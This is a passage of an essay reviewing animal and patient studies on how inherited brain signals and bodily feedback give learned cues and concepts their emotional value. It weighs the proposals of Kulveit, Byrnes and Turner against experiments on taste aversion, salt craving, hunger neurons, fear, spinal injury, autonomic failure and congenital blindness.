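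Genes seem to specify which kind of input a teaching signal can attach to. They evidently don't specify the flavour, since rats learn to avoid saccharin, which their ancestors never encountered. Genes could specify the kind of input because taste and vision enter the brain along nerves in predictable places. Such a bias would make nausea unlikely to attach to an exercise bike. It would help less with Byrnes's example of a spider landing on a friend, because both the spider and the friend are seen. It would help even less with being cheated, which a person can discover by seeing, hearing or reading about it.

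### How a late stomach ache finds the right flavour

Food poisoning may begin hours after a meal, when the brain's response to the flavour is long over. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, investigated how the brain links the flavour to the illness. They gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and, half an hour later, an injection of lithium chloride to make them ill. Two days later, mice that had first tasted the drink at that meal avoided it, while mice that had already drunk it safely on four days still preferred it to water.

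Cells in the hindbrain called CGRP neurons, after a molecule they produce, carry the malaise signal to the central part of the amygdala. The researchers considered three ways this signal could become linked to the flavour. The neurons that responded to the flavour might stay active until the illness began, the malaise signal might reactivate them, or it might activate different neurons that later became part of the memory.

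To find out, Zimmerman and colleagues recorded the same neurons in the central amygdala during the drink, the illness and the later test. The new flavour activated 34% of them, and water activated 11%. Almost all of the flavour neurons became less active once the mouse stopped drinking, which rules out the first possibility. When the researchers stimulated the CGRP neurons with light half an hour later, the flavour neurons became active again, while the neurons that had responded to water barely changed. Lithium also reactivated the flavour neurons, unless the researchers had destroyed the CGRP neurons beforehand. At the later test, the flavour neurons that the malaise signal had activated most responded to the drink more strongly than before.

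This is a detailed answer to Turner's question of how an inherited signal could reach a learned representation. The malaise signal doesn't need to be wired specifically to the neurons that represent grape Kool-Aid. It reaches many neurons in the amygdala, and those that a new flavour recently activated respond most. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the flavour leaves a chemical tag on these neurons. A new flavour raised the activity of an enzyme called protein kinase A in the amygdala for tens of seconds, whereas a familiar one had little effect. The team hasn't shown that a tag lasts for half an hour, or how well the signal would single out the flavour that caused the illness if a mouse had tried two new drinks.

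The experiments also don't prove that mice learn because their flavour neurons become active again. Destroying the CGRP neurons prevented this reactivation and impaired learning, but it also removed everything else these neurons do. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (2025) reports that a separate group of CGRP neurons responds while a mouse is drinking something pleasant. Silencing CGRP neurons only during the drink, before any illness, was enough to prevent an aversion. The malaise signal also contributes to learning, because Zimmerman and colleagues weakened learning by inhibiting the connection from the CGRP neurons to the amygdala only during the illness.

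Stimulating CGRP neurons with light also gave mice an aversion to a new flavour without lithium. The gut normally starts the signal, but activity within the brain can replace the gut's input. For taste aversion, the proposals of Kulveit and Byrnes are nearly the same, because a signal about the body is also the inherited signal that trains the aversion.

### A hated lever becomes attractive

A taste aversion changes what an animal wants by adding a bad experience. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) changed what rats wanted without giving them any new experience of it.

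The researchers fitted 12 rats with a tube that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat received a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and no liquid followed a third lever. Nothing the rats did to the levers changed what they received. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

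One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of it. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed, grasped, nibbled and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Near the end of the lever's appearances, over 80% of them also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when something tastes good. They liked the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them gnaw any lever.

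Robinson and Berridge delivered the salt again only after this test, and the rats now reacted to it mainly with signs of pleasure. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever lost most of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the very strong solution since the day of the test.

The lever experiment used only twelve rats, but nearly all of them changed their behavior, and older experiments had similar results. In those, salt-deprived rats drank more of an almond or banana solution that had once come with salt, and went back to places where they had tasted salt. But those rats might only have known where to find salt. The lever experiment shows that the cue itself can become attractive, even after a rat has learned to find it repulsive.

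### Why stored value makes the wrong prediction

With the correction of one fifth from the juice example, the simplest theory of reward learning updates a cue's value by the rule

V ← V + 0.2 × (r − V),

where V is the stored value and r is the reward that follows. If a squirt of strong salt is worth −1, then after 50 squirts the lever's value is almost exactly −1.

The injections don't alter V, so the theory predicts that the rats will still avoid the lever. Nothing follows the lever in the test, so r is zero, and V rises from −1 to −0.8 and then −0.64 but stays negative. Even if salt had arrived and each squirt were now worth +1, V would have risen to −0.6, −0.28 and −0.02 and become positive only after the fourth squirt, yet the rats approached the lever before the first.

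A more complicated learner that stored separate values for the lever in different bodily states wouldn't do better here, because the rats had never been short of salt and had no experience from which to learn the lever's value in that state.

The value of r does depend on the body's state. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, their dopamine neurons fired more slowly than usual. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger bursts than sugar did. Inherited circuits can reverse the teaching signal, but this happens when the rat tastes the salt, which is too late to explain why it approached the lever.

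### Rival explanations of the salt result

Robinson and Berridge explain the result by combining a learned value with the brain's current state at the moment the cue appears. They use a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), in which the cue's attraction is roughly

r + log κ,

plus a term for later rewards. Here r is the learned value and κ (kappa) represents the current state. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. With a learned value of −1 and natural logarithms, the lever becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 2.7. Adding is essential, because multiplying −1 by a larger number would make the lever more repulsive.

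But if κ rose for every cue, the sugar lever and the third lever should have become more attractive too. The rat must also remember which lever predicts a salty taste. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say that the rats used a memory of the sensation rather than of its value.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate prediction for each type of reward and weights each one by the animal's present need:

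V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …,

where each V is the predicted amount of one type of reward and each m is how much the animal currently needs it. Suppose the lever predicts 1 unit of salt. If the weight on salt is −1 in a well-fed rat and +1 in a deprived one, the lever's value changes from −1 to +1 as soon as the need changes. The sugar lever has its own prediction and weight, so it stays the same.

This explains the pattern across the levers more simply than a single κ does. But the evidence from the brain is slight. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that some responded more to pictures that predicted banana and others to pictures that predicted juice. They call this a preliminary test.

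Another possibility is that the rat plans. It knows that the lever leads to salt, imagines the salt and judges how good it would be given the rat's present condition. Millidge and colleagues object that such calculations are complex and probably need the cortex. Even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs. This shows that an animal can make such adjustments without planning, but not that rats do so. Planning would also leave part of the result unexplained, because the rat has never enjoyed strong salt and would still need some way to recognise that the imagined salt is good.

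Byrnes addresses that point in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) with a model in which predictors learn to signal to the inherited control circuits that salt is about to arrive. The prediction is the same whether or not the rat is short of salt, but the circuits respond to it differently. Genes can build in the rule that salt is good when sodium is low, because both the taste and the deficiency reach these circuits along fixed routes.

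Byrnes compares the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems to contradict it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know that sugar water would quench their thirst. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever.

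Byrnes suggests that timing explains the difference. The salt arrived as soon as its lever had been out for eight seconds, while the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open its flap. He proposes that forecasts of bodily events fade quickly when an outcome is some steps away, and that the inherited circuits therefore received no forecast of the sugar water. In a related experiment, rats that had learned to press a food lever while hungry kept pressing it when full but seldom opened the flap to reach the food, so they adjusted to being full only when they were close to eating. The smell of food at the flap could explain this, although Byrnes cites a later study that examined the effect more carefully and also found that distance matters.

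Robinson and Berridge instead think such failures occur when rats rely on remembered results of their own actions, and that an instant change requires a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by varying the delay between the salt lever and the salt during training. If Byrnes is right, a long enough delay should prevent the sudden attraction even though the lever still predicts salt.

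People's thoughts about status or death often concern events years away. If Byrnes is right that a forecast fades within seconds, it could make someone tense at an immediate threat, but another process would have to make them care about a distant one. Byrnes assigns that role to a separate prediction of how good or bad a thought is overall, which he thinks can spread back through many steps.

On any of these accounts, the lever becomes attractive because the rat has learned that it predicts a taste, and an inherited system assigns value to that taste. The salt result therefore isn't evidence of a direct pointer. It does show that inherited circuits can turn a learned cue from bad to good without any further learning about it.

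### Hunger neurons that respond before a meal

If Byrnes is right, learned forecasts should be detectable inside the hypothalamus. A good place to look is its AgRP neurons, which drive eating. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* explains that stimulating these neurons makes animals look for food and eat intensely, while inhibiting them stops animals eating. Researchers traditionally assumed that hormones in the blood controlled AgRP neurons. On that assumption, a hungry mouse's AgRP neurons should have stayed active until a meal restored its hormone levels.

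Knight and colleagues recorded from these neurons in awake mice through an optical fibre. According to *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior*, detecting food reset the neurons' activity well before the mice ate. *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions* describes the change as a rapid, temporary inhibition that influences how much heat brown fat produces. The mouse's body therefore starts to adjust before it eats.

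Some of the hunger neurons' response to food could be an inherited response to its smell. The review of smell reports that the neurons respond to how appealing and energy-rich a food is, and suggests that mice probably judge this from smell and remembered sensory cues. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* provides more informative evidence from recordings of individual cells, whose activity changed within minutes, and even seconds, in response to cues that the mice associated with food. A clearer test would use a sound with no natural connection to food. If the hunger neurons did not respond to the sound at first, but did after the mouse learned that it signaled food, the information must have come from learning.

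This is the return path that Kulveit's proposal requires. The hypothalamus can use the information without a concept of a feeding bowl or a laboratory technician, because it only needs a signal that energy is coming.

Hunger also affects the cortex, particularly the insula, a region folded into the side of the brain that receives much of the information about taste and the state of the body. *The Effects of Overfeeding on the Neuronal Response to Visual Food Cues* notes that in people, hunger increases the insula's response to pictures of food and overfeeding reduces it. The pictures contain the same information in each case, so the body's state must be affecting how the brain processes them.

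A learned cue can also overcome fullness. *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning* describes full mice that ate more in a setting where they had learned to expect food. The setting activated the insula, the central amygdala and part of the hypothalamus. *Translational Perspectives on Binge-Eating* (2026) reports that inhibiting the insula weakens rodents' reactions to food cues. The insula therefore contributes to the reaction, but these findings don't show whether it stores the link between the cue and food or only passes on information about the cue.

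### Bodily feedback and learned fear

Hunger and nausea begin in the body, so bodily signals unsurprisingly teach animals about food. Fear is a harder test of Kulveit's idea, because the pain signal from a foot shock reaches the brain directly, before the heart starts to race. If feedback from the heart and lungs helps animals learn to fear a tone paired with the shock, the body contributes to that learning beyond transmitting the original pain.

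The evidence about how the link first forms is mixed. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* (2025) describes neurons in the back of the mouse insula that respond to thirst, malaise and freezing, often to more than one. After fear conditioning, these neurons signalled a defensive state that lasted over an hour. Without their activity during the shocks, the mice still learned the aversion but did not avoid places more than usual during that hour.

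On the other hand, Rodríguez, Ceric and colleagues (2020), in *Interoceptive Insular Cortex Mediates Both Innate Fear and Contextual Threat Conditioning*, cite their earlier finding that switching off the bodily-sensing part of the insula impaired rats' memory of a frightening sound. Blocking protein production there immediately after training also impaired it. The conflicting results could both be correct if the insula is unnecessary during the shock but helps to preserve the memory afterwards. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested rats with a collar that a cat had worn, and concluded that the same region contributes to the inborn fear of cat odour. If so, the insula does more than give learned fears their force.

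Bodily feedback seems to have a clearer role in maintaining and revising fear. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing* found that a mouse's breathing rhythm influences the front of its cortex and helps keep the mouse frozen, but does not start the freezing. The paper suggests that bodily feedback may prolong an emotion once something else has triggered it.

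Extinction is the gradual loss of a learned fear of a tone when the tone keeps sounding without a shock. A study summarised in the review *Memory Trace for Fear Extinction* found that the insula combines predictions from the senses with feedback from the body to produce a teaching signal that can maintain or weaken fear. Stimulating the vagus nerve, a major route between the organs and the brain, disrupted this balance in much the same way as inhibiting the insula.

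This is the best support for Kulveit in the fear experiments, because it suggests that signals from the body help determine whether a learned link survives. It could also solve part of the false-alarm problem in Byrnes's model. Even when no shock follows, a tone might keep its link as long as the heart still responds to it.

However, according to the same review, vagus stimulation can improve the learning of movements through acetylcholine, the chemical that Byrnes suggests might control how fast predictors learn. Stimulation might therefore change the rate of learning without conveying anything about the heart. A better experiment would alter the heartbeat during extinction without directly stimulating the nerve, and compare mice with and without a working insula.

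### How experience changes an inborn escape

In the salt experiment, the inherited response to a prediction changed with the body's needs. Inherited responses can also change through learning. An untrained mouse flees or freezes when a dark shape expands overhead, but the response fades if the shape appears repeatedly and nothing happens.

*Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025) shows that this fading lasts a long time and extends beyond the situation in which the mice saw the shape. Activity also fell in the superior colliculus and in the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem area that helps to produce defensive behaviour. When the researchers then paired the shape with a shock, the mice quickly became afraid of it again, but activity in these two areas did not recover.

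A group of neurons in the hippocampus was active during both the original fear and the fear that followed the shock, but the mice needed these neurons only for the learned fear. Mice that fled from the shape before and after the shock might have looked alike, but they depended on different circuits. Researchers who saw a mouse flee only after the shock could easily have mistaken its learned fear for an intact inborn reaction.

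*Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* (Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues, 2021) identified one place where such control can happen. The ventral lateral geniculate nucleus, a small area deep in the brain, sends inhibitory signals to the superior colliculus. Its activity depended on whether the mouse had met a threat before, and was low just before an escape. Stimulating the area abolished escape, while suppressing it made mice flee more readily. The area therefore inhibits an inherited reaction by an adjustable amount. These findings don't establish which part of the brain learns how much inhibition to apply.

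An adjustable cue detector complicates Byrnes's account. In the worked example of his predictor, a scuttling spider always produced a teaching signal of 1. If harmless encounters reduce that signal to 0.5, further sightings will weaken the trained link too. That might be useful to someone who lives among harmless spiders. But it also means the signals that train learned concepts depend partly on earlier learning, so genes do not control them completely.

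### From salt to status

Inherited signals can set the value of a learned cue and reset it when the body's needs change. This is well established for food, and the experiments on fear suggest something similar. However, none of the animals had to learn a concept as abstract as status. The tongue has receptors for salt, and the brain has cells that respond to malaise. A lever or flavour matters to the rat because it predicts something that these inherited sensors can detect.

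A useful next step would be to repeat the salt experiment with company in place of salt. Researchers could raise rats without ever leaving them alone and teach them that a lever predicts the arrival of an unpleasantly pushy companion. They would then isolate the rats for the first time and show them the lever without bringing in a companion. If the rats approached the lever at once, an inherited need for company would have changed the value of a learned social cue.

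Even that would not explain Rita's remark, because the listener cannot smell or touch a low opinion as a rat can smell and touch a companion. Bodily signals could give that opinion its force only if the listener's earlier experience had connected being despised with an event that the inherited circuits detect, such as an angry face, a blow or being left alone.

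## Patients who lack bodily signals or parts of the brain

A person who has lost the feeling in most of their body can say whether an insult still hurts as much as it used to, which a rat can't do. If Kulveit is right that learned concepts matter to people mainly through the changes they sense in their bodies, people who lose those signals should feel weaker emotions and care less about things like respect and family.

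Links between concepts and feelings that formed before a patient lost bodily signals may last, so most adult patients can show only whether people need those signals to keep existing feelings. To learn whether people need the signals to form such links, we have to study people who lacked a signal from birth, or adults who came to care about something new after losing one.

Most research on these patients tested William James's 1884 proposal that an emotion is the perception of a bodily change, so that fear consists partly of noticing one's own pounding heart. James was explaining what feelings are, whereas Kulveit is explaining how concepts come to matter. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that James's theory doesn't explain why some events make us run away and others don't. Kulveit's answer is that the older circuits start the bodily reaction.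 A patient who felt less fear but avoided danger as carefully as ever would fit James's theory better than Kulveit's.

### Emotion after a spinal injury

The spinal cord carries signals between the brain and most of the body below the head, so a higher injury cuts off more of the body. Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, interviewed 25 male veterans, five with injuries at each of five levels of the spinal cord. Half of them had lived with the injury for 11 years or more. He asked each man to compare his feelings during a notable emotional experience before the injury with those during a similar one since. The table shows how many of the five men at each level reported a weaker feeling, with the number who reported a much weaker one in brackets.

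| Level of injury | Fear | Anger | Sexual excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 5 (4) | 5 (2) | 5 (4) |
| Upper chest | 5 (3) | 5 (1) | 5 (4) |
| Lower chest | 4 (1) | 4 (2) | 5 (1) |
| Lower back | 4 (0) | 3 (1) | 5 (1) |
| Base of the spine | 0 (0) | 3 (0) | 4 (0) |

Fear depends most clearly on the level of the injury. One man with a neck injury dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he couldn't reach it, and was surprised afterwards that he had not felt afraid. Three of the five men with the lowest injuries reported more fear than before their injuries. But the incidents they described were all about falling, and all three walked with crutches or an artificial leg.

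Another man with a neck injury still shouted and swore when he saw injustice, but he said his anger had lost its heat and called it "a mental kind of anger". He said he did it because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him. So he could still recognize unfair treatment, which is close to an item on Turner's list, and he responded to it based on what he expected other people to do.

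Other feelings did not decline. Of the 25 men, 23 said they had become more likely to weep or feel a lump in the throat at goodbyes, in church or during a touching film. The man with the mental kind of anger said he had a strong need for close relationships with women and cared about sex only when he felt close to his partner. A man with an upper chest injury felt less desire than before, but did not think he had ever been in love until now. Hohmann does not say whether this man met his wife before or after the injury. If it was after, he became attached to a new person without most of the signals from his body. This is only one man's remark, but it concerns love for a particular person, which is hardest for the proposal to explain.

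Hohmann's method could have exaggerated the losses. He asked for a particularly notable experience from before the injury but only a comparable one from afterwards, so the earlier experience would often have been stronger even if nothing had changed. He also did the interviews himself, after years of working with such patients had led him to expect weaker feelings. On the other hand, Hohmann was himself paraplegic. An earlier, able-bodied interviewer had found few changes, but some of the men admitted that they had given that interviewer false answers because they did not want to seem odd.

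Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, tried to fix these problems with 37 patients. They asked each patient for two experiences that were similar in what had happened and how much it had mattered to the patient. Patients then marked the statements on a list that applied. Some statements described bodily sensations, such as shaky hands, and others described thoughts and urges, such as wanting comfort.

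| Average score | Patients | Before injury | After injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, thoughts and urges | 23 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Fear, bodily sensations | 23 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Anger, thoughts and urges | 32 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Anger, bodily sensations | 32 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Only the rise in the first row was statistically reliable. It was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a fairly small effect in the opposite direction from Hohmann's. When patients directly rated how the intensity of their fear had changed, 5 reported a decrease, 19 no change and 12 an increase. Among the 14 patients with neck injuries, the ratings for five emotions also pointed mostly towards stronger feelings.

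Surprisingly, the bodily scores did not fall. Bermond and colleagues suggest that phantom sensations, like those people feel in a missing limb, partly made up for the lost signals. If so, the study is a weaker test than it appears, because the patients still felt as if their bodies were reacting. However, patients with higher injuries did report fewer bodily sensations of fear than the others, without reporting noticeably fewer frightened thoughts and urges.

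This study may have had its own bias. The interviewers asked about emotions since the injury in the morning and emotions before it in the afternoon, and the programme was so tiring that some patients needed two days. Tired patients may have ticked fewer statements about the older experiences, which would also have been harder to remember. I therefore put little weight on the reported increase, but the study is still good evidence against a large loss of emotion.

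Patients' opinions about their own feelings are also not very stable. After the researchers explained at the end of the study that most theories of emotion give a role to feedback from the body, about a fifth of the patients changed their minds about how emotional they were. This could help explain Hohmann's result, but it is also a reason to doubt any study that relies on patients' ratings of their own emotions, including this one.

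Bermond and colleagues list several other studies that found no general loss, including one from 1985 in which 29 patients rated eight feelings. A 1975 study did find that patients with neck injuries described less arousal when looking at pictures of attractive women, but all those patients were in hospital, while most of the others answered at home. More recently, Pistoia and colleagues compared people with complete spinal injuries to healthy people. The injured group had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes, but recognized emotional faces normally (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016, *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*). Other studies have thus mostly not supported the large losses Hohmann reported, though a smaller change in how fear and anger feel remains plausible.

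### The signals that survive, and autonomic failure

Even after a complete spinal cord injury high in the neck, the brain still receives a good deal of information about the body. In *The neurobiology of interoception and affect*, Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist describe one set of nerve pathways through the spinal cord and another through the vagus nerve, which reaches the brainstem directly. Chemical signals, including hormones, can also reach the brain in the blood. Hohmann's patients could still cry and feel a lump in the throat because nerves above the injury control the tear glands and throat. This helps explain why sentimental feelings survived, but it doesn't explain why they grew stronger.

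Pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age or later, damages the nerves that adjust the heart, blood vessels and other organs. The patients' bodies do not produce the normal automatic reactions, so there is little change for the brain to sense. They can still tense their muscles, which a person with a neck injury mostly cannot do.

*Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001) reports brain scans of people with this disease. Activity in part of their brainstem differed from healthy people's whatever the task, and activity in parts of their cortex differed depending on the situation. Their brains were therefore responding to the missing feedback, but their emotions were only subtly impaired.

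A later study, *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), tested such patients' abilities as well as their feelings. The patients did as well as healthy people at recognizing emotional expressions, at working out what others were thinking, and on other tests of social understanding. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, and that result needs confirmation, according to the study.

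The patients also performed normally on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks and must learn which ones lose money over time. This is the most informative result for Kulveit's proposal, because the patients had no earlier experience of the decks. They learned to prefer some decks and avoid others without the normal changes in heart rate and sweating. But a player can also choose by keeping a rough count of wins and losses, and choosing a better deck is very different from coming to love someone.

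The 2004 study suggests that habits formed earlier protect people who develop the disease late, as perhaps do "as if" representations, in which the brain simulates a bodily change that has not happened. Feldman and colleagues likewise speculate that what people sense of their bodies depends more on the brain's predictions than on actual changes in the body. Either idea would let Kulveit explain why adult patients seem normal, but it would also bring his proposal close to Byrnes's.

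### People who never had the signal

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They can't have learned what a burn or a broken finger means by connecting it with their own pain, so their reactions to other people's injuries are a better test than the reactions of someone who lost a bodily signal as an adult.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), a study of these patients, starts from the suggestion that we understand another person's pain by simulating it with the brain systems that process our own. If that were the only way, someone who has never felt pain should be unmoved by the sight of an injury. In 2009, Nicolas Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of people with this condition and a comparison group as they watched videos of painful events. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* reports that pain-insensitive people can empathize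 with others' pain, and that several brain regions, some involved in emotion, seem to make this possible.

The patients may do it differently, though. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the comparison group appeared to simulate the pain in a more bodily way. In the patients but not the comparison group, higher scores on an empathy questionnaire went with more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective. Danziger and his colleagues suggest that the patients used perspective-taking to make up for the missing simulation.

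These patients are evidence against the idea that a concept can only get its emotional force from the bodily signal that seems to match it, but not evidence that people can do without bodily signals altogether. Someone who can't feel pain can still feel sick, hungry, frightened or lonely, and has seen other people scream and cry. The sight of a crushed hand could have become connected to any of these. Byrnes's account allows for such a substitute, since a predictor trained by the observer's own distress could respond to another person's distress without having learned from pain.

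Möbius syndrome provides a similar test for the face. People with this condition are born with facial paralysis, so they have never felt their own face smile or frown normally. According to *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, they still experience emotions and recognize other people's expressions normally. Feedback from the face is evidently unnecessary for both, although these people still receive signals from the rest of the body.

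### Damage to the insula, amygdala and cortex

Spinal injuries may leave too many bodily signals intact, so damage to the part of the cortex that receives them might be a better test. The insula is a prime candidate because animal experiments suggest that it helps maintain learned fears. In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, Damasio, Damasio and Tranel studied a man who still had feelings after a brain infection at age 48 damaged his insula on both sides. They propose that circuits below the cortex produce basic feelings, while the cortex mainly connects them to processes such as imagination and decision-making.

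Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, likewise found that a patient remained emotionally aware of pain despite bilateral damage to the insula, the amygdala and another region of cortex often active during pain. One well-documented patient is enough to refute the claim that nobody can feel anything without an insula. But the Damasios and Tranel propose that the cortex's remaining role is to connect feelings to thoughts. If so, a patient who feels pain could still have trouble forming new connections between the two.

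The amygdala matters more for Byrnes's proposal, because he places many of the predictors there. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* describes a patient called S.M., whose amygdala is damaged on both sides of the brain. Researchers found it hard to make her afraid but could produce other emotions in her normally. In a later experiment, Justin Feinstein and colleagues had three patients with this kind of damage inhale carbon dioxide, and all three had panic attacks.

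These patients could still feel fear. Feinstein and his colleagues point out that earlier experiments had used frightening sights and sounds, which the cortex processes, while inhaled carbon dioxide seems to act through the brain's sensing of the body. That fits Byrnes's division of labour well, because the inherited reaction survived while the damage impaired the route by which the outside world normally triggers it. The researchers also suggest that the amygdala normally helps to restrain fear, so patients without one may be more prone to panic. With only three patients, it is hard to say how much this contributes.

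The same patients could help distinguish Byrnes's proposal from Kulveit's. Suppose an experimenter showed them an unfamiliar picture each time they inhaled the gas. They would sense an intense bodily reaction, and their cortex could learn that the picture predicts it. If that learning is enough to make a concept frightening, the picture alone should later make their hearts race. If the connection has to form in the amygdala, they should know that the picture predicts the gas but react to it calmly. The experiment may never happen, because a patient would have to agree to panic several times.

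Some children are born with almost no cortex. When such a child smiles or cries, the reaction can't depend on a concept in the missing cortex, and the brainstem and hypothalamus probably produce it. This agrees with Damasio and Damasio's argument in *Pain and other feelings in humans and animals* that human feelings do not depend exclusively on the cortex. But these children can't describe what they feel, and the rest of their brain can still learn, so a child who brightened at a parent's voice might have learned to do so without any concept of a parent. Such cases are evidence that some social and emotional reactions are inherited, but they show little about how those reactions become attached to concepts in an ordinary brain.

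### A strong and a weak version of the proposal

The strongest form of the interoceptive proposal is that a learned concept moves a person only when it produces a bodily change that the person senses. This is unlikely, because people with spinal injuries still get angry at injustice and form close relationships, and people with autonomic failure still judge social situations well. No patient has lost every bodily signal, but patients with neck injuries have lost so many that they should show a large and obvious loss of emotion if the strong version were right. The more careful studies do not find one.

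In a weaker version of the claim, bodily signals are one of several ways concepts acquire value, and they can intensify a feeling once it has started. Hohmann's patients described roughly this effect when they said that their anger had lost its heat. This version is probably right, but it does not support Kulveit's confidence that bodily signals are what let genes point to love of family, because signals that pass directly from the inherited circuits to the rest of the brain could serve much of the same function, as Byrnes proposes.

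An intermediate possibility is that people need bodily signals when a concept first acquires its force but can manage without them later. The evidence from adults who lost these signals hardly tests this, apart from the gambling task and the man who said he was in love for the first time. Researchers could test it better by interviewing parents who had one child before a spinal injury and another afterwards. If the intermediate version is right, these parents should find it harder to become attached to the second child, even if they love the first as much as ever. The study should include only parents who could hold and care for both children, because a parent who can't pick up a baby loses much more than bodily signals.

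## People with unusual senses or upbringings

People born blind have never seen a face, followed another person's gaze or watched two people hug. If genes make people care about each other through those sights, or through a concept that forms in one fixed part of the brain, people born blind should care less about others. Turner uses this point in an appendix to *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* to argue against one way genes might reach a learned concept.

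### Turner's argument from blindness

Turner imagines that people learn concepts in reliable positions relative to each other. The brain might learn to detect edges in one area, shapes in a neighbouring one, and people in a third at a predictable distance from both. An inherited circuit could monitor that third area and trigger reward whenever the person concept was active. But people born blind develop "dramatically different functional areas", so Turner expects their concept of a person to lie somewhere else. The circuit would monitor the wrong area, and they would lose whatever it contributes to caring about others. Since they do care about others, he concludes that the circuit either contributes little or, more probably, doesn't exist.

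Turner cites no evidence that the concept moves or that blind people care as much as sighted people do. Everyday contact with blind adults makes the claim about caring very plausible for them, but researchers have mostly measured other things. The review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (2026) reports that blind infants seek contact and start interactions less often than sighted infants, and that they sometimes freeze when someone touches or speaks to them. This doesn't necessarily mean that they are less interested in people, since a baby who can't see the speaker may be keeping still to listen.

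Blind children take longer than sighted children to learn to work out what other people believe. In one study by Brambring and Asbrock, children heard a familiar song with an unexpected ending, then had to say what an absent friend would expect to hear. Sighted children reliably passed such tests at about 5.1 years and blind children at about 6.7. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found lower scores among 23 totally blind children aged 7 to 10 than among 60 sighted children. But a child can love someone without being able to pass these tests.

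Even if blind people care just as much, Turner's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because several inherited circuits could each be enough to make a person care. The same reasoning would imply that the cute-face detector he accepts is unimportant or absent, since blind parents love babies they have never seen. A safer conclusion is that no visual cue is necessary, because voices, touch and smell can also make a person care. Byrnes's proposal allows for this, since voices as well as faces trigger his proposed signal that a person is present.

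### Where people born blind think about other minds

Turner is right that blindness changes the brain a great deal. In *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, Bedny and Saxe (2012) describe how the visual cortex of people born blind comes to respond to sound, touch and grammar. It responds more to sentences than to harder tasks that don't involve language. When experimenters briefly disrupt it with magnetic pulses, blind people make mistakes producing verbs, while sighted people do not. People who lose their sight later in life don't develop this specific response to language, even after decades of blindness. Some researchers suspect that the visual cortex of sighted people also receives signals from language areas, which would make the change less radical than it looks.

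The regions involved in concepts change much less. In one experiment that Bedny and Saxe review, blind and sighted people heard the names of tools and animals and compared the sizes of the things named. In both groups, tools produced more activity towards the middle of the underside of the temporal lobe, and animals produced more towards the outer side. In another experiment, verbs activated the same part of the left temporal lobe in both groups. This area responded as strongly to "to think" as to "to kick", although researchers had suspected that it stored images of movement.

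The closest test of Turner's premise concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel. In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, Pascual-Leone, Bedny and Saxe (2009) scanned adults blind from birth as they listened to stories. Some stories were about a person's beliefs and others about physical representations such as photographs, which can also be out of date or wrong. A second experiment compared stories about beliefs that came from seeing or hearing something with stories about bodily sensations such as hunger and stories without people.

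Blind and sighted adults used brain regions in similar places when they heard about someone's beliefs. These regions included the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on each side of the brain. They responded more to beliefs than to photographs or hunger, even when the belief came from seeing, which the blind listeners had never experienced. This is good evidence against Turner's claim that the relevant concepts move to a radically different place.

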